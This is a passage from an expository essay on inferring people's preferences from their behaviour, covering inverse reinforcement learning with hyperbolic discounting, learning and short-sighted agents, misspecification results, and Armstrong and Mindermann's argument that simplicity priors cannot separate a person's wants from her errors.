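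Rawat and Rust trace this kind of inference to cognitive science, where Baker and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people understand each other's actions by running a model of planning in reverse. In a later version, called Bayesian theory of mind, the person being observed cannot see the whole state of the world and plans using beliefs that may be false. The analyst therefore updates beliefs about the person while that person is still updating beliefs about the world.

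People also overlook things that are in plain view. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, 2025) estimate what a driver tends to attend to from the driver's actions. They tested the method on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The test shows that the method can handle realistic scenes, but not how well it would estimate what a human driver attends to.

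### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes closer

The planners in the last section discount exponentially, multiplying the weight of a reward by the same factor for every step of delay. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a large body of behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + *kd*). The constant *k* sets how steeply the weight falls. With a *k* of 1, a choice between 6 points and 10 points one step later looks like this:

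| When the person chooses | Value of the 6 points | Value of the 10 points | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the 6 points are available at once | 6 | 5 | 6 points |
| Three steps before that | 1.5 | 2 | 10 points |

An exponential discounter never reverses a preference in this way, because three extra steps of delay shrink both values by the same factor. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

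Suppose a man faces each of these choices ten times. He always takes the 6 points when they are at hand and always commits himself to the 10 points when he chooses ahead. An analyst assumes exponential discounting at 0.9 per step, with softmax noise, and estimates what the two rewards are worth to him. In the best-fitting estimate, the smaller reward is worth more than nine tenths of the larger, though the true figure is six tenths, and the analyst has to attribute the rest of his behaviour to noise. The fitted model also predicts that when he chooses ahead, he will commit himself to the smaller reward 56 percent of the time, which he never does. An error that always goes in the same direction is a sign that the assumed planner is wrong, but the analyst will see it only if the data include choices made ahead. With only the close choices, the exponential model fits perfectly and the analyst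 concludes that the man prefers the smaller reward.

Knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically still doesn't settle how they plan, because it leaves open what they do about their own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. Membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 point, so joining and exercising looks better than going home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 point, so going home looks better. Three people with these same wants can behave in three different ways:

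| Planner | Attitude to the coming change of mind | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the original plan | Joins and exercises |
| Naive | Does not expect it | Joins, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Expects it and plans around it | Never joins |

An analyst who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that the naive person likes paying membership fees or made a random mistake. The sophisticated person would look like someone who doesn't care about fitness. One way to tell the two people apart is to offer each a contract that commits them to exercise. The sophisticated person should be willing to pay a little for it, because it makes the original plan possible. The naive person would see no need for it.

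### The doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that estimates wants, beliefs and discounting together. A hypothesis about a person has five parts: a reward function, a set of beliefs about the world, the discount constant *k*, an amount of noise, and a type. The type specifies whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis given the person's actions.

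To calculate the probability of the actions under a hypothesis, a program simulates the planning of such a person. Leaving out uncertainty about the world, the expected value of taking action *a* in state *s* at a delay of *d* steps is

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is what the person expects to do there. A naive planner predicts a′ as though her later self will see that choice from d + 1 steps away. A sophisticated planner predicts a′ with the delay set back to zero, which is how she will see the choice when she gets there. In their tests, Evans and colleagues gave every value of each part within a fixed range an equal starting probability, and the possibilities were few enough for a computer to go through them all.

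The tests take place in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, reaches the second doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Someone with steady wants and full knowledge would have gone to the closer doughnut shop or carried on to the café. The model yields two possible explanations, that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and was tempted when she got close. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

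Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second doughnut shop. This is what a sophisticated planner with wants like Alice's would do. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there and settled for the café when she found it closed, like the man who wanted coffee on a Monday. The model then keeps both explanations. Under the second, the more certain Beth was that the noodle shop was open, the stronger the evidence from her walk that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

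In the third case, the same person goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's long route there. The model gives a 59 percent probability that this person prefers the café, although they chose it less often. Without time inconsistency, the model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the long walk as noise. The 59 percent depends on the starting assumptions and rises if the analyst initially assumes that very noisy behaviour is unlikely.

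Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, people without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. One wrote of Alice's walk that "the temptation was too much to fight", but false beliefs and simple preferences were more common explanations. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because it explains the routes only if the values of the café and the doughnuts fall within a narrow range. In the third, 27 of 50 people thought that the person who chose doughnuts twice preferred the café.

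The 54 percent figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, since if they did, everyone should have said doughnuts. The greater weakness is that the experiments compare the model with other people's guesses. Alice and Beth are paths on a map, so they have no actual wants to check those guesses against. If people share a mistaken theory of temptation, a model that agrees with them will be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

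With real people, an analyst could intervene, for example by telling Alice that the first doughnut shop is open. This should change her route if she passed the shop because she didn't know it was open, but not if she was tempted on the way to the café. The analyst also has to assume that what Alice really wants is given by her undiscounted rewards rather than by what attracts her at the door of the shop, since no observation of her route can confirm this.

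### Which errors in the assumed planner do harm

No model of planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a wrong one does. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data but the wrong planner. The method then settles on a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour when fed to the analyst's planner, and this may not be the person's own reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when it is still good enough by either of two standards. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the person's true reward function, and the looser one only requires it to agree about which policies are best. Their theorems give these results:

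| Error in the assumed planner | What the analyst still gets right |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount of softmax noise | The ranking of all policies |
| Wrong form of noise, although the best action is still the most likely one in every state | The best policies |
| Any mistake in a planner assumed to be perfect | Nothing guaranteed |
| Wrong discount rate | Nothing guaranteed |
| Wrong account of what actions lead to | Nothing guaranteed |

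The second row holds for the version of the softmax planner that values the future as if all later choices will be perfect. The harmless errors all concern random slips, and even these matter when comparing how strongly different people want things. Biases are more dangerous because they can make a worse action the most likely one, as with the naive gym member, who reliably goes home.

The discount rate is a worrying entry in the table because published estimates of how people discount vary widely. The woman who orders dessert on 73 percent of evenings might have a true discount factor of 0.8 while the analyst assumes 0.9. Under the analyst's planner, any reward function in which dessert is worth 1 plus 0.9 times the value of being rested will reproduce her behaviour. One such function assigns −20 points to being rested and −17 to dessert. At her true discount factor, that function would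 make ordering worth −17 points and skipping dessert worth −16, so she would be better off never ordering. She actually orders on most evenings because ordering is better for her by 1 point.

If the analyst had assumed 0.801, the mistake would occur only if the reward for being rested were below −1,000. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct discount rates would give nearly correct reward functions, but left the question open. They took it up in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), where they measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. They prove that an error in the assumed discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they regard as very large.

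Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging by this measure. A man who chooses tea on 50.1 percent of mornings has almost the same policy as one who chooses it on 49.9 percent, but the two rank tea and coffee in opposite orders. An observer who sees only a limited number of their mornings could easily mistake one man for the other.

These worst-case theorems show that a method cannot guarantee a good answer, but not that it usually gives a bad one. The error about the tea drinkers has low stakes, since neither man minds much what he gets, but the measure of distance counts only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. In the diner example, the damaging reward functions become more extreme as the error in the discount rate shrinks. An analyst who can rule out in advance that being rested is worth −1,000 points is safe from that reward function. Skalse and Abate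 agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is not excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of planning caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them. Making models of planning more realistic therefore seems worthwhile, even though nobody can make them exact.

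Even when an analyst models a person's bias exactly, more than one reward function can fit the person's behaviour. Suppose a hyperbolic diner with a *k* of 1 gives tomorrow half the weight of today and orders dessert on 73 percent of evenings, and the analyst knows how she plans. Her choices fit a reward function with 2 points for being rested tomorrow and 2 for dessert, but they fit one with 4 points for being rested and 3 for dessert equally well. If she came to give tomorrow a weight of 0.9, ordering dessert would be better than skipping it by 0.2 points under the first function and worse by 0.6 under the second. The analyst therefore cannot tell whether she would prefer to skip dessert if she were more patient.

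In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. It arises in any environment that ends after a limited number of steps and in which actions make some difference, whenever the two ways of discounting give different weights to the next step. It affects resolute, naive and sophisticated people. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn from a person's biased choices what they would choose without the bias. Evans and colleagues got definite answers about the café and the doughnuts partly because their model assigns points only to restaurants, within a fixed range. That may be reasonable in such a small world, but in a richer one the analyst would need some other reason to exclude the alternatives.

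### People who are still learning

Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may watch a western, a musical and two thrillers before finding out that she likes thrillers. Her early choices do not show what she likes, though they are not mistakes in the ordinary sense. An analyst who assumes a fixed policy will give them the same weight as her later ones.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulations to measure how much inference suffers when a program ignores that a person is still learning. A simulated learner moved around a five-by-five grid with two rewarding squares. There were 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4 percent. After 181 runs, a program that treated the learner as having a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 percent. Treating someone with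 a fixed policy as a learner was about as bad. The precise account of learning mattered less, since a program that correctly assumed the person was learning, but used the wrong value for one setting of the learning rule, still gave the true reward function at least 20 percent over most of that setting's range.

Surprisingly, they also found that a learner can reveal more about what they want than an expert. For example, a machine might have two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana at random. Someone who understands the machine has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing about their taste. Someone who is still learning might press the left button, get an apple and press it again, which suggests that they like apples. If they switch to the other button, they probably wanted a banana. Their choices reveal their taste because they falsely believe that the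 button makes a difference. In another test, four reward functions all produced the same settled policy, so no amount of expert behaviour could have distinguished them. When the learner's choices were not too noisy, the program could identify the right one with near certainty from how the learner's behaviour changed. This gets round the ambiguity described in the last section, but only because the program knew how the learner turned experience into new choices.

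Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can guarantee under weaker assumptions. The learner sees the reward from each action, and the observer sees only the actions. Their weakest assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that the learner's latest action is the best one. If the film subscriber loses 30 points in total while finding out what she likes, and no two genres differ by more than 1 point an evening, a service that always recommends the genre she chose last will lose at most 31 points.

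But the observer may never find out how much she likes each genre. Someone who settles on thrillers may like them slightly more than comedies or a great deal more, and the paper proves that, for any method of estimating the strength of her wants, there is some no-regret learner for whom the errors persist. To learn the strengths, the observer needs the stronger assumption that her choices follow the softmax formula and that her own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The observer can then simply pick the reward function whose softmax probabilities match how often she has chosen each option so far. This method also requires knowing the amount of noise and, to fix the overall level of the rewards, their sum.

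All of this work assumes that the person's wants stay the same while her knowledge improves. If her choices are still drifting after years of experience, that assumption or the assumption about learning must be wrong. It is harder to notice when her choices settle before she has learned what she likes. A subscriber who never tries documentaries may settle on thrillers after a week, and her record will look just like that of someone who has found her favourite. An observer can check by getting her to watch a few documentaries and seeing whether her choices change. Letting people practise before recording them can also reduce the problem, since Giles and Chan found that the early runs misled the program most.

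### People who look only a few steps ahead

Even experienced people plan only so far ahead. The Google Maps researchers allowed for this by using a horizon of ten road segments for every driver at every junction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the horizon change from moment to moment. Its model has a single reward function but several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. Another part of the model weights the planners according to the current situation.

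They fitted it to people playing two simulated road tasks, one in which 52 people crossed a street on foot and one in which 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. On episodes held back from the fitting, they checked how often the action that a model considered most likely was the one the person took:

| Model | Crossing the street | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
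| Horizon that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves predictions, and the model did better when its mix of planning horizons could change within episodes rather than only between them. But a model that simply imitates people predicts their actions even better. On the motorway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as imitation. The case for the more complicated model therefore depends on whether its reward function is a better estimate of what people want, and the study has no independent measure of that.

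The new reward function is also similar to the old one. The correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the motorway, while two runs of the new method with different random starting points gave about 0.80 and 0.87. So changing the assumed planner altered the inferred wants only slightly more than repeating the analysis did, and most of the improvement in prediction must come from a better account of how people plan. This agreement may be reassuring about the standard method, but both methods could share an error. In all ten kinds of street situation that the researchers compared, the reward function favoured stepping forward over waiting, although people waited more often in six of them. One would expect this difference if people want to cross but also want to avoid being hit.

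Kim and colleagues compared their estimates of people's foresight with questionnaires to test whether the estimates reflect something real, and the results give weak support. More anxious people varied their planning depth less when crossing the street, with a correlation of about −0.3, but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task performance. More impulsive people changed their depth more when a car was near. On the motorway this correlation was 0.42 after the same adjustment, but the measure there was poorly reproducible between runs of the analysis.

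The model has to assume that a person's wants stay the same when their foresight changes. Otherwise, a pedestrian who suddenly cares more about safety would look like one who has started to think further ahead. The researchers propose testing the measure of foresight by putting the same person under time pressure, which earlier studies suggest makes planning shallower. The estimated planning horizon should then shrink while the estimated rewards stay the same. If the rewards changed instead, the model would have failed to separate foresight from wants.

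### People who are known to fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how far wrong people can go, whereas all the methods so far describe how they go wrong. For each person observed, the analyst declares the largest regret that the person's policy could have. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which every person's regret stays within the bound set for them.

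Suppose the woman who orders dessert every evening values being rested at 2 points and gives each evening 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If the analyst assumes her policy has no regret, dessert must be worth at least 1.8 points to her. If the analyst allows a regret of up to 8, dessert could be worth as little as 1 point, and she may be the short-sighted diner. The analyst doesn't need a theory of why she falls short, whether it is impatience or a false belief about sorbet.

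The new method's advantage appears when many people each know something different. In one experiment, simulated walkers crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each walker knew only one. The standard maximum-entropy method gives high rewards to whatever people do often. Since 19 out of 20 walkers miss any given shortcut, the reward function it infers favours missing them all. Under that reward function, the true best policy had a regret of 0.56 with one walker and 0.55 with all 20. With the new method, the regret fell from 0.39 to 0.04. The researchers also prove that such a recovery of the reward function is possible when no single person is close to the best policy, provided that together they cover enough of the possibilities.

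They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. After learning from all five, the model preferred the fully correct answer to one with at most a single error 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The results depend heavily on the declared bounds. Bounds that are too tight can exclude the true reward function, and bounds that are too loose exclude very little. The observed behaviour can never contradict the bounds, because a reward function that gives everything the same number satisfies any bound. To avoid choosing this function, the researchers choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform some policy known to be much worse. When the bounds are unknown, they advise starting with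 loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on other data.

This is practical for arithmetic, because anyone can check the answers. To infer a person's wants, the analyst would need outside evidence of how far she falls short, such as a reliable judgement that one month went better for her than another. The analyst cannot calculate her regret from her behaviour alone, because the calculation requires the reward function the analyst is trying to find.

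## Whether simplicity alone can separate wants from errors

Each method in the last section assumes something about people, such as that they discount hyperbolically or that their regret stays within a known bound. It would be more convenient to assume nothing specific about people and use a general preference for simple explanations to choose the planner and the reward function together. If that worked, an AI system could use a complete record of someone's behaviour to work out what they want and where they go wrong.

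### The hope that wants are like physical laws

If people met an intelligent alien species with its own values and typical mistakes, and the aliens willingly helped with research, thousands of researchers working for generations would presumably come to understand what the aliens value. If they then did the same for a second and a third species, the work would begin to look like the discovery of physical laws. Solomonoff induction already describes mathematically how an ideal reasoner would discover such laws, so one might expect a similar description of how to discover values.

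The argument is persuasive partly because the alternative seems so odd. If nobody could learn an alien's values from the outside, it is hard to see how one person could learn another's, and people plainly do so to some extent. People also criticise their own choices. Someone who buys a coat only because it was in a sale may later think she was silly to buy it, rather than conclude that she has no idea what she wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) still offers hope, with a hypothetical procedure for learning a user's values and acting on them.

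But researchers can't test a claim about values against new observations, as they can a physical law or a forecast of the aliens' behaviour. Two teams could both predict everything the aliens do, disagree about which actions were mistakes, and never make an observation that settled the disagreement. The researchers would also bring human ideas of what a mistake looks like, so their success wouldn't show that induction alone was enough.

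Committees raise another difficulty. Suppose three trustees choose a restaurant for their annual dinner by majority vote:

| Trustee | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Italian | Indian | Thai |
| Ben | Indian | Thai | Italian |
| Carol | Thai | Italian | Indian |

A committee of trustees might vote for Italian food over Indian, Indian over Thai, and Thai over Italian. Each trustee has a consistent ranking but the committee doesn't, so an observer who treated it as one person would conclude that it was biased. To say what the committee wants, the observer has to decide how much weight to give each member. If the trustees always reached compromises that no member could improve on without making another worse off, their choices would fit some weighted sum of the members' utility functions, at least when they could also choose lotteries. Real committees often don't reach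 such compromises. Even for one that always did, the weights that gave a fair bargain among last year's options may give an unfair one among new options.

A single person's wants may be more divided than the hopeful argument accounts for. The woman in the restaurant could have one set of wants that she pursues badly, or two sets that guide her choices at different times.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

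Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has everything that observation could supply. The observer knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, and what every action leads to. For simplicity, they also assume that the policy picks one action in each situation and that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

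Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The woman may love dessert, hate it, or care only about seeing Norway, and in each case some planner leads her to order dessert every evening.

This ambiguity is worse than the kind that remains when the observer knows the planner. With a known planner, her response to a new dessert that didn't disturb her sleep could show how much she values rest. With an unknown planner, that response doesn't help, because the whole policy already includes it and the one-line proof still applies.

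Armstrong and Mindermann read the result as a case of the is-ought problem. Hume argued that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without some further premise. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". This reading fits well if the reward function stands for what an AI system ought to bring about on her behalf. It fits less well if a want is a mental state that causes choices, as Hausman holds, because then her wants are facts about her, like her blood pressure, and the problem is the more ordinary one of inferring a hidden cause from its effects. Hidden causes sometimes leave other traces, so on Hausman's view the theorem limits what the observer can learn from behaviour, but perhaps not what the observer could learn in some other way.

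Armstrong and Mindermann consider how much harm an assistant could do if it knew nothing about the planner. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for programs whose reward signal may be corrupted. For any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

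A short argument shows why. Write V(R) for the value of the assistant's policy under a reward function R. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of this value, so each point the assistant gains under R is a point it loses under −R. Adding the two regrets gives

Regret(R) + Regret(−R) = (highest possible V(R)) − (lowest possible V(R)).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies gives the theorem.

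Suppose the assistant decides each evening whether to bring the woman a dessert. Dessert is worth either 1 or −1 point to her, and going without is worth the opposite. If the assistant always brings dessert and she doesn't want it, the regret is 2 points an evening. If it brings dessert on alternate evenings, the regret averages 1 point an evening whether or not she wants it, and no other plan guarantees less. An assistant with good reason to think she likes dessert can expect to do much better than this worst-case bound, which raises the question of where that reason could come from.

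### Three short descriptions of one diner

Results like these are among the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that a learner who assumes nothing can't expect to do better than chance. The usual remedy is a simplicity prior, which favours simpler hypotheses. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls expecting Kolmogorov complexity to help here too. Armstrong's paper with Mindermann explains why it may not, by constructing three planner-reward pairs that are absurd but short to describe.

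All three reproduce everything the woman does, in every situation:

| | What she wants | How she decides | What an assistant that served her wants would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent diner | Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | Follows her routine whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| Contented diner | 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the best option at each moment | Keep her doing it |
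| Contrary diner | −1 point for doing whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Takes the worst option at each moment | Stop her doing it |

The contented diner never makes a mistake, and the contrary diner makes one every time she acts.

Her morning complaints don't help, because complaining is also behaviour. A complaint can favour the short-sighted diner over the dessert lover if the observer assumes that people complain about what they didn't want. But the contented diner gets one point for ordering and another for complaining. If she says, "I do have preferences, and this isn't one of them", the indifferent diner's routine includes that sentence. All the pairs give the same probability to every observation, so the evidence never changes the prior odds between them.

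These pairs are short because each can be built by adding a little to the shortest pair that fits the woman's policy, whatever that pair is. A brief instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the shortest pair into a program for her policy. For the indifferent diner, another brief instruction wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and the reward function is zero everywhere, which takes almost no space. This pair is longer than the shortest one only by the length of those additions. For the contented diner, the wrapper is a reward function that runs the policy and gives 1 point if the action matches. Her planner picks the best option, which in most programming languages needs only a loop. The contrary diner's pair adds two minus signs to the contented diner's.

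Armstrong and Mindermann prove that each of the three pairs is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest, where *c* is the most that these conversions can add to the length of any pair in the chosen language. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how big *c* is. They call a language reasonable if its *c* seems intuitively low enough, and they argue but do not prove that ordinary languages qualify.

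In a simplicity prior, even a modest *c* can matter a great deal. Suppose the shortest pair takes a million bits and the wrapping adds 500. The two programs are nearly the same length, but the prior makes the shorter one about 10¹⁵⁰ times as probable. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted the paper to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, a reviewer similarly objected that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant, so the result isn't very informative unless someone shows that the constant is small. The theorem therefore leaves open whether Occam's razor would choose one of the absurd diners. It would not if a sensible pair were the shortest and the wrapping took hundreds of bits.

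### A diner who always fails

Reversing the sign of a reward function costs much less than 500 bits. Take any pair that fits the woman's policy, with planner p and reward function R. Define a new planner, −p, that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, it restores R and returns the same policy:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

If p is a sensible planner and R is what the woman really wants, the negated pair describes someone who wants the exact opposite and gets everything wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the two pairs differ in length by at most *c*, and the difference is probably tiny here, because converting one pair into the other takes only two minus signs. This holds whether or not the sensible pair is short.

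At first sight this looks disastrous, since an AI system that acted on the wrong pair would be as harmful as it could be. But its effect depends on what the system does with its uncertainty. Suppose the negated pair is one bit longer. The original then has a weight of 2/3 and the negated pair 1/3, and the average reward function is

2/3 × R + 1/3 × (−R) = R/3.

Whatever maximises R/3 also maximises R, so a system that maximises the average would do exactly what the woman wants, even though it gives a probability of one third to her wanting the opposite.

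For the dessert lover, always ordering is worth 12 points more than never ordering. Averaging her pair with its negation changes that figure as follows:

| Length of the negated pair | Weight on the original pair | Average gain from serving her dessert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits longer | 80% | 7.2 |
| 1 bit longer | 67% | 4 |
| The same | 50% | 0 |
| 1 bit shorter | 33% | −4 |

So the assistant serves dessert as long as the original pair is shorter by any amount. But it underestimates how much dessert matters to her. If serving dessert took 5 points from somebody else, the assistant should still serve it because she would gain 12, but it would refuse because it expects an average gain of only 4. A system that acts only when it is 95 percent sure of doing no harm would do nothing for her.

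The sign of the last bit is therefore crucial, and it may depend on how someone set up the language. Engineers often write a controller as a program that computes costs and takes the action with the lowest cost. If an observer read the costs as rewards, the same program would describe someone who wants rewards but always takes the action with the lowest one. It isn't obvious that either form is shorter.

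One fact about the woman would be enough to exclude the negated pair. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. The negated reward function implies that the commenter wanted to be stabbed. Nearly everyone would rightly reject that conclusion, but because of what they already believe about people, not because of the length of a program.

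Averaging offers less protection against the contented diner. Suppose the woman is really the short-sighted diner, for whom always ordering is 8 points worse than never ordering. The contented diner gets 1 point for each dessert she orders, or 10 points in total at the same weight of 0.9 per evening. If the contented pair is one bit shorter, and a point counts equally under both hypotheses, serving dessert has an average gain of 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 8 = 4 points, so the assistant keeps serving it. If both pairs have negated partners that are one bit longer, the average gain shrinks to a third of that and the decision stays the same. The indifferent diner doesn't change the decision either, because her rewards are all zero.

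For a system that averages, then, the main danger is that it will conclude that people want whatever they do, rather than that it will do the opposite of what they want. This conclusion is an extreme form of the old assumption of revealed preference. Whether the system reaches it depends on whether the contented pair is shorter than the sensible one.

### Is the sensible explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that no reasonable pair of planner and reward comes close to the minimum length, where a reasonable pair is one that agrees with human judgements about which choices are rational. They offer arguments rather than a proof because, they explain, anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely enough for a proof would probably have solved the whole problem.

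Part of their case is that human error is complicated. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this anchoring effect for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. From any pair, one can calculate how much value the person loses by her choices in every possible situation. The loss is always zero for the contented diner and always 1 point for the contrary diner. For a reasonable pair, the losses form an enormous and irregular table of numbers, and the pair must contain enough information to generate it.

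But a long program may still be the shortest one that produces the woman's behaviour. Her behaviour is also complicated, so every program that produces it will be long. We can't tell from the number of human biases whether the reasonable pair is longer than necessary.

A description can also contain more information without being longer. "The squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000" is much shorter than the list it describes, and it includes a rule that the list leaves out. Similarly, a planner and a reward function might be the shortest way to write down the woman's policy, and they would also provide the table of her losses without making the description longer. Each absurd pair would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because it would consist of the sensible pair, as the shortest program for the policy, plus a wrapper.

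A better version of the argument from information compares what the two pairs generate. The reasonable pair generates the policy and the table of losses, whereas the contented pair generates the policy and a table of zeros. A compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated photographs has to be bigger than one that unpacks into only the first. In the same way, the reasonable pair must be longer than the contented one unless a short program can get from the policy to the losses. In their submission, Armstrong and Mindermann explicitly assumed that no such program exists and proved the result from that assumption. The same reviewer at first called the assumption strong and unjustified, then found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The reviewer also recommended more emphasis on simplicity and less on the regret bound, which Everitt's group had already proved.

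Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers, economists and psychologists have looked for a simple rule for calculating the losses from the policy for a very long time and haven't found one. That is some evidence that no short program can do it, but it is weaker than it seems, because a short program can take a very long time to run. A program that tries all planner-reward pairs in order of length, stops at the first that fits the policy and calculates the losses would take only a few lines to write, but no computer could finish running it for a human being. If the reasonable pair happens to be the shortest, this program gives the right answer, and we would still expect people to have failed for centuries to find a practical method.

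The remaining argument is that people disagree about what counts as an error. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any reasonable pair includes information about the culture and personality of whoever made the judgement, and even about how they were asked the question.

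This seems to me their strongest point, although it supports a slightly different conclusion.

If one observer regards the nightly desserts as a weakness and another regards them as a harmless pleasure, at most one of their pairs can be the shortest. A simplicity prior might favour one of the pairs, but the other observer would have no obvious reason to accept that the length of a program shows what the woman wants.

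People sometimes use simplicity to judge each other's motives. A man might say that he wants to help the poor but give little, give it where others can see, and never ask whether it does any good. One can still hold that he cares about the poor by adding a separate excuse for each of these facts, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. Most observers would prefer the simpler account. The two accounts also make different predictions, for example about whether he would give anonymously, so observers are using simplicity in the ordinary way, to guess what he will do next. The hard cases are those in which the competing accounts make all the same predictions.

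### The comparison with physics

If the argument against simplicity works for wants, it may work for physics too, which would be a reason to distrust it. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws that turn them into everything that happens later. Absurd alternatives are easy to construct here too. One starts with an empty void and has a single law that this exact history then occurs. Another puts the whole history in the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both can be written using the shortest program for the history, so both are nearly as short as the shortest pair of laws and initial conditions.

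The arguments for the conjecture also apply to physics. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history doesn't, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that this kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. Its example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over the angels, but an engineer could use either to keep a satellite on course. The ambiguity matters for a person's wants, because an AI system might do very different things depending on which account of them it tried to satisfy, even if the accounts agree on all her behaviour. A commenter on the post gives a disturbing example. One account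 of a coffee drinker is that she would rather drink less but fails to. Another is that she wants heroin, since she would go on taking it if she tried it, and that her mistake is not having started.

The contrast is slightly overstated. The post's discussion also mentions someone who cares about angels and so has a reason to want to know which theory is true. Physicists also use laws for more than prediction. To ask what would have happened if the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed the Earth, they change the conditions and keep the laws. If the only law were that this exact history occurs, the dinosaurs would die whatever conditions the physicists changed.

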